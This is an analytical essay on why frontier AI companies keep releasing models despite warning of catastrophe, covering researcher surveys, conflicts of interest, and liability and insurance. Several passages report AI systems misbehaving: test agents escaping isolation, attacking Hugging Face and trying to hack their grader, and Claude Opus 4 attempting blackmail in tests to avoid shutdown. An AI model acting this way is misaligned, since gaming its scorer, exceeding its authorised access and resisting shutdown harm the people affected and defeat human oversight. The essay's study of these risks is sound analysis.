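# Why AI companies deploy fast despite the dangers they acknowledge, and what AI researchers are responsible for

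## Companies that warn of disaster and keep releasing AI

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The chief executives of all three have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, but their companies continue to build and release more capable models.

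The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the puzzle with a story about a taxi driver. With a family in the back seat, the driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree to it. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. He grants that nobody has a reliable probability for the AI model, that the stakes are larger on both sides, and that the driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks each of these differences obliges Altman to be more careful than the driver. That is less clear for the stakes, since a product useful to many millions of people is worth much more than five minutes, and the labs rest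 much of their case on such benefits. The story also leaves out the oddest feature of the real situation, which is that Altman himself has been warning people about the dangers of AI.

For years mainly specialists discussed this topic, but it reached a mass public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of gambling with people's lives. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that his post drew more than 110 million views. The article compared the labs to an aircraft maker whose head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

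### From training to release

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, the company runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights until it predicts text well. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so the company has to test the model after training to find out how it behaves.

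Most frontier labs have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab continues training or releasing it. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's, from December 2023. Staff tested each model in four areas: breaking into computer systems, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting on its own. They rated the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating, which determined what the company allowed itself to do with the model. OpenAI has since revised the scheme, and Anthropic and Google have similar ones.

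Deployment means putting a trained model to use. Companies deploy models internally, for use by their own staff, before releasing them to customers. Häggström points out that internal deployment starts even before the tests are complete, because staff cannot test a model without running it. If a model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers would be the first people it could manipulate. Companies now also use models internally for much more than testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies, so a model that no customer has seen may already be helping to build its successor.

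Release is therefore the last of several decisions to go on. The company has already decided to begin pretraining, to let staff use the new model, and to let that model work on the next one. Even the start of pretraining is a real choice. Anthropic moved it from November 2026 to January 2027 for its next model, to protect the weights better and improve the model's behaviour, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a company to assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one, according to Diario TI's summary of his proposal in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

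In its 2023 report on GPT-4, which Häggström quotes, OpenAI wrote that the model "is probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that the question needed further research. It then released the model. The assessment turned out to be right, or at least nothing terrible followed, but OpenAI had approved the release without ruling out a danger it acknowledged.

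### Misuse, loss of control and alignment

In AI, catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of all humanity. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes the two routes that experts mostly worry about. One is misuse, where a person uses a powerful model to cause harm. For example, someone with no laboratory training might get a model to guide him step by step through making a dangerous virus. The other is loss of control, where an AI system pursues something nobody asked for and people cannot stop it.

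A small case of the second kind has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could hack, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

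Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The Hugging Face agents failed in this respect when they were given a test and targeted its scorer. Alignment does not by itself prevent misuse, since a model that reliably does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to poison someone, so developers add separate safeguards. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman now doubt that alignment would be enough even to prevent loss of control. In an essay of 30 November 2026, which The Business Times quoted in *Beyond our control*, they wrote that a system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and they meant this to include a perfectly aligned system.

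### What the company heads have said

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and executives from Microsoft. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made current AI possible, also signed. The New York Times counted more than 350 names in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement contains no probability and no promise to stop or slow down, so a company head could sign it and approve a release the same day without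 contradicting it.

In July 2023 Amodei put the risk that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", as Fortune (2023) reported, and Häggström traces Amodei's range of 10 to 25% to an interview that year. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). According to the same article, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, puts the risk at up to 20%. Musk added that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but described himself as an optimist.

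Altman's most quoted remark is from January 2023, when he said the bad case is "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*. He was still warning of danger in November 2026, when he said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

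The percentages do not deserve much weight. "Really badly" is not the same as extinction, and Axios notes that some people who give such figures mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. No method exists for measuring the probability of any of these outcomes. Hinton, who gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, says that anyone who offers one is making a wild guess. Outside the companies, guesses range from the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, that such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

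In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to reading his numbers as if AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what builders and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is a fair point about what such a probability means. It also makes his 25% estimate more awkward for him, because the estimate must then include a forecast of how his own industry will behave.

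Some people take the warnings for advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Axios reported this reaction when Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon a few weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. The sale went ahead in mid-November and was the largest in history, according to The Business Times, and Amodei's next warning came two weeks later. Amodei was already working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before he had a company to advertise. That is evidence against the suspicion but not proof, because a warning can be both sincere and good for business. His early work also counts against the simplest explanation of the companies' conduct, which is that their leaders haven't noticed the danger. Häggström calls that explanation untenable.

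AI companies have kept releasing models quickly. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and disclosed that the model had tried to blackmail engineers in internal safety tests when it believed it was about to be shut down. The company called this behaviour rare and confined to tightly constrained scenarios, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recounted in *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can't Slow the Race*. Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. In the autumn of 2026 Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei. Amodei estimates that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. He believes progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026,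 mainly because AI now helps build AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the second half of that year, but neither intends to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote, "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Explaining and excusing

Why the companies keep releasing AI and who is to blame if that is wrong are separate questions. A driver who injures a pedestrian may have been speeding because he was late for work. That may fully explain the accident, but it does not weaken the pedestrian's claim against him.

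Häggström offers four possible explanations: the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, each company's belief that humanity is better off if that company builds it first, a confident culture of "we can handle it", and short-term commercial incentives. He suspects that all four contribute, but adds that "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it". A commentary that NDTV carried in September 2026 gives another reason, which is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it.

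Why companies keep building AI and whether they should are easy to confuse, because the people involved give the same reasons in answer to both questions. Amodei says he will not stop because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that he and his colleagues would stop if they ever came to believe otherwise. These beliefs explain the company's conduct if they actually motivate him and his company, and if the company would act differently without them. Whether they justify that conduct depends on whether they are true and are reason enough to put people at risk who had no say. A belief could motivate a company without justifying what it does, and a company could also do the right thing mostly for the money.

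Here, discounting a threat means giving it less weight in a decision than its full expected harm, whether for good or bad reasons. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as 100 lives.

The discount can arise in several ways. Decision-makers may think the danger is lower than their critics do, and perhaps lower than the figures they give in public. Whether that is a mistake depends on whose estimate is nearer the truth. The loss may fall mostly on other people, or it may be far off while a release brings in income this quarter. The prize of being first may also outweigh the danger. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei himself has called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it at all. This last form fits the definition only loosely, because a company can give the danger its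 full weight and still decide that the prize is large enough to justify it.

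## What AI researchers believe about the danger

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect AI to do more good than harm, but about half also see at least a 10% chance that it ends in human extinction or something comparable. If nearly everyone in AI thought a catastrophe was about as unlikely as a large asteroid strike, that would largely explain why companies deploy fast, but most of these researchers don't think so.

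### Surveys of researchers

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These figures are based on 1,321 answers, because participants were randomly assigned one of three similar questions and this was the broadest. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% of them (2,778) took part, according to its *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people would not take part because of their views on risk, and participants were paid. AI Impacts has run much the same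 survey four times since 2016.

Grace's team repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the same broad question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

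In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as people who can see the future and hides how unsure they are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their central question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks.

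The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 3% figure does not mean that the other 97% think extinction improbable. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, although nearly all of them insure against it. Grace's respondents ranked their worries much as the UCL researchers did. In 2024, 83% of them called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

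Many researchers are also both hopeful and alarmed. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. Researchers who hold both beliefs and keep building AI are probably weighing the danger against the benefits or leaving it to others, since they don't dismiss it as tiny. Researchers also disagree about what to do about the danger. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

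All these answers predate the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, which gives only a hint of opinion since then. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. That is close to the 2024 result, though the question and sample were different.

### What a median of 10% means

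The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and it is a poor summary when they are widely scattered. Researchers' answers to the 2023 question ran from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median would be 5% and their mean 17.2%. If the most worried researcher then moved from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 23.2% but the median would stay at 5%.

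The mean is more useful than the median for estimating expected harm. Someone who gives each of the five a one-in-five chance of being right should act on a probability of 17.2%. By the same reasoning, the 2024 survey implies about 18%, not 10%. But trusting every respondent equally is a strong assumption, and the mean depends heavily on the people who answered 90% or 100%, some of whom may not have thought about the question for long.

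The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 also overstates the change in opinion. The mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more.

The wording of a question also changes the answers, sometimes illogically. One of the three questions in 2023 asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI. Because that is one of several routes to catastrophe, the answers should have been lower than for AI in general, but the median was 10%, twice the median for AI in general. Wording also affects predicted dates. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

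In a 2023 experiment that AI Impacts discusses, Ezra Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that nobody has repeated the result, and that a person who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, so the experiment gives little reason to reject the median. But people whose answers can change that much probably had no settled number in mind.

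The surveys also share a weakness with the company heads' figures, in that respondents may have different outcomes in mind. Grace concedes that her results do not separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large.

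People who didn't reply may see the risk differently from those who did. If everyone who ignored the 2024 survey put the risk below 10%, only about 4% of those invited put it at 10% or above. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the suspicion that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they felt strongly about the subject. The UCL survey is more vulnerable to this bias, because the answers the team analysed came from about 4% of those invited. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the questionnaire.

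A bigger gap here is that neither survey captures the frontier labs well. Portfolio reports that Grace's sample probably includes too few of their staff, because the labs now publish less at the conferences she samples from. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The people who approve releases may think differently from the wider field that these surveys describe.

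### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and believed that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

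Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to seek certain means to it, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of his respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who knew it less were more likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. When Field gave his respondents a short text on AI risk, they barely changed their minds. Grace's finding that people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median answer also counts against his explanation. Ignorance may explain some of the scepticism, but the best-known sceptics know the arguments very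 well.

### The case that the danger is small

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that a new method changes little until someone builds products with it and organisations learn to use them, which takes decades, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. That leaves time to apply ordinary controls, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system can access. They regard a catastrophic loss of control as speculative, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than build policy around superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers hold roughly this view.

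The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face challenges this view because it happened during a test, before slow adoption could offer any protection. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, according to which the agents escaped from an isolated environment, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on ordinary controls such as isolation, which failed here at a company with more expertise than almost any other. They could answer that the isolation was badly made and that better security would have held. One incident can't decide between these readings. Their view would gain support if such escapes became rarer as companies tightened their controls, and lose it if more capable models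 kept escaping.

The camps disagree less than they appear to. Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a piece with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had forecast superintelligence within a few years, and some of his co-authors. They agreed that alignment was an unsolved problem and that AI should not control critical systems. Kapoor believes that AI is a normal technology, but in the autumn of 2026 he said that it might give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in computer security, as Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reported.

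Yann LeCun puts the risk lower still. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as 0%. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that humans have this wish because of how they evolved.

Many researchers share his doubt about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up today's approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). In the Cybernews poll, more than half thought artificial general intelligence would take a technological breakthrough. But a breakthrough could come soon, and a system can do serious damage without matching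 people at everything. By September 2026, AI had helped scientists design new viruses and was answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

LeCun may be right about the wish to dominate, but his conclusion does not follow. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a system may seek control over computers or people simply because it helps achieve some other goal. The Hugging Face agents broke into a company's computers to get at their test's scorer, with no ambition to rule anything. This is a small example of the mechanism that worries safety researchers, though it is very far from overpowering humanity.

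Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI safety research for putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers call for rigorous assessment. She is right about the evidence, but a risk that no one can measure may still be large. Her own example, AI in the operation of nuclear systems, could cause a catastrophe.

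In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether alarm about extinction crowds out other concerns. They ran online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about it and no less worried about present harms. The experiments do not show how governments divide their money and time, which may be the critics' main concern.

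The sceptics give good reasons to distrust any particular number, including 10%, and to doubt that disaster is close. They give much weaker reasons for an estimate near zero, because it would require confident predictions about how future systems will behave, and their own doubts about forecasting apply to such predictions too.

### Beliefs bent by interest

A low estimate of the danger is more suspect when it comes from someone who profits from it, because of motivated reasoning, the habit of testing unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones, usually without noticing. The best evidence for this habit comes from outside AI. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to predict the judge's award. Students playing the plaintiff predicted more than students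 playing the defendant, although both had read the same file. The gap shrank when students learned their role only after reading the file.

This probably affects people with shares in an AI company too, but the claim that it lowers risk estimates at the labs is largely conjecture. In Field's survey, respondents from industry agreed slightly more strongly than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but only about a sixth of respondents worked in industry. In the larger 2023 survey, AI Impacts found median risk estimates of at least 5% in both groups.

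The theory that self-interest biases beliefs doesn't fit the lab leaders well, because they give high estimates of the danger when their interest would seem to favour low ones. If self-interest does bias them, it may affect other beliefs, such as the belief that their own company is the safest one to build the technology. People who work on AI risk have interests too. A safety researcher's career depends on the danger being real, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts itself focuses on existential risk. Grace answers that such surveys have been easy to fund, so she has little reason to please funders.

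Self-selection can produce a similar result without anyone deceiving themselves. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. If many people act as these two did, the labs will fill up with staff who think working there is right, even if no one changes their mind. Selection can also bring worried people together. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the typical audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at around 50%.

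Nanda and Ladish spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It found the interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented. When SMARTmania reported on the series, Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews. The interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how many.

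The evidence for a gap between private and public opinion is even weaker. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that executives soften their words in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were locked in a race.

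This is one man's testimony, but others soon gave their own estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to the notes to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). They may have held these views privately for years, or the events of the summer may have changed their minds. An anonymous survey of all staff at the labs would be far better evidence than statements from volunteers.

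### Telling a biased optimist from an informed one

Two engineers might both put the risk at 1% for the same reasons: companies caught the 2026 incidents early, tests are improving, and people will not hand over control of anything vital. If one owns shares in a frontier lab and the other teaches at a university and owns none, the shareholder's reasons are no worse, but outsiders have cause to check them rather than take the shareholder's word for the 1%. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited listeners to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

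One check is to ask when the belief began. An engineer who thought the risk was 1% before anyone offered her a job is in the same position as the students who read the file before they learned their role. Another is to see whether she holds good and bad news to the same standard. If she dismisses a frightening test result because the scenario was artificial, she should not rely on a reassuring one from an equally artificial scenario.

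Forecasts provide a harder test because they can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares AI experts with the public and with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In spring 2026, each group predicted the length of software task that AI models would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The figure was then 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Experts, superforecasters and the public expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively. The superforecasters predicted faster progress than the experts, which is not what one would expect if the experts were exaggerating the progress of their own technology.

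In Grace's 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters use all their evidence, no one should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, yet every revision here was towards an earlier date. Four surveys with different respondents can't prove a bias, but they suggest that the field has been too slow to expect progress.

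None of this tests the 1% estimate itself, because no one will be left to check it if it is badly wrong. An optimist can still make smaller predictions that can be checked sooner. For example, anyone who predicted in early 2026 that test agents would stay inside their isolated environment was wrong by August, while a prediction of occasional escapes without serious harm has held up so far.

LeCun shows how hard it is to sort a real person into either category. He spent more than a decade at Meta, which had good reason to welcome a low estimate of the danger. But his opinion that language models are a dead end was unwelcome at a company spending heavily on them, so his salary doesn't easily explain his views. He has since co-founded a company that pursues a different approach, so he now has a stake in being right about language models too.

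## Whose losses a company counts

A company can estimate a danger correctly and still accept far more of it than the public would, because most of the loss would fall on other people. Economists use the word externality for harm that someone does to others without paying for it, such as the damage a polluting factory does to fishermen downstream. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the narrower term hazard externality for the added danger that others bear when a frontier lab goes faster.

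### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of global economic output. The expected loss is $10 billion. The company that makes the model is worth $1 trillion, and its shareholders can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If the release would earn $500 million, the company gains $400 million on average, while the world as a whole loses $9.5 billion. The company gains on average from any release that earns more than $100 million, which is a hundredth of the $10 billion that society should require.

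The same gap affects spending on safety. A precaution that costs $80 million and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $50 million, so a company that cares only about money will skip it. A worse catastrophe wouldn't change that decision, because even if the harm doubled to $200 trillion, the company would still have only $1 trillion to lose.

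These figures are invented, and the gap could be smaller in practice for two reasons. The people who run AI companies may care about strangers' lives as well as the share price. Customers may also gain much more from a model than they pay for it. If the release in the example were worth an extra $20 billion to its users, releasing the model would be better for society despite the $10 billion of expected harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm but could collect only part of the benefit would be too cautious.

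### Why lawsuits come too late

The usual way to make a company count other people's losses is to let those people sue. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this fails when the injurer is too poor to pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

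Such companies take on too many risky activities and too little care in carrying them out. In Shavell's model, spending more on care lowers the probability of an accident, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. From society's point of view, the company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. The company instead stops when the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected payments. If the harm is a hundred times what the company owns, it stops when another dollar would still prevent $100 of expected harm.

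The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. In the example above, strict liability gives the company no reason to buy the $80 million precaution, which would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million. Under a negligence rule, the company would buy the precaution if a court would count it as reasonable care, because doing so would remove its whole expected liability of $100 million.

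This works only if courts know what reasonable care is. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that after a road accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a lab that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so standard precautions may not be enough. Weil therefore wants frontier AI to fall under strict liability, which the law already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

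Strict liability alone would not make companies pay for the largest disasters, because the company would be bankrupt or no court would be left to hear the case. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making companies pay punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court would therefore add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

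American courts would resist this. They usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the ordinary damages. This award would be 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

The risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen is harder to estimate. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. If a jury put the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the company would owe $10 billion. At 1 in a million, it would owe $100 million. Qualified witnesses disagree by more than that factor of 100. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the risk easier to estimate.

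Near misses also have to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. For the company in the example, which could cause a harm 100 times its own value, there would have to be at least 100 near misses per catastrophe, each bringing a fine as large as the company's value. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also concedes that companies might work to eliminate the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. A lab could train a model to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits, which would remove the public's warning if the underlying fault remained.

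Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, suggests collecting the money earlier. A company would deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed a model without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The penalty would then not depend on a court still working after a disaster. But in Tan's model of two competitors, the right deposit is twice the loss that a global catastrophe would cause each of them, which he admits is impossible to post. He argues that a smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe releases. The scheme would also need a certifier whose tests could distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

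### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could make a company pay for risk in advance. If an insurer sold full cover for the release in the example, a fair premium would be $10 billion, and the company would go ahead only if the release earned more than that. Weil wants the required cover to grow with the model's dangerous capabilities, so that a lab could not deploy unless it found an insurer or raised enough capital of its own.

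Insurance can also make companies more careless. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that insurance improves care when insurers can see how careful a customer is and adjust the premium. When they can't, the customer has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay. An insurer can test a lab's released model, but it would find it much harder to observe how staff use an unreleased one. Shavell also considers letting only companies with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. That avoids this problem but shuts out smaller companies whose activity is worth the risk, and no lab has enough assets to cover the losses from a global catastrophe.

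Insurers spent 2025 and 2026 reducing their exposure to AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, as The Decoder reported in *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* (2025). WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap* (2026).

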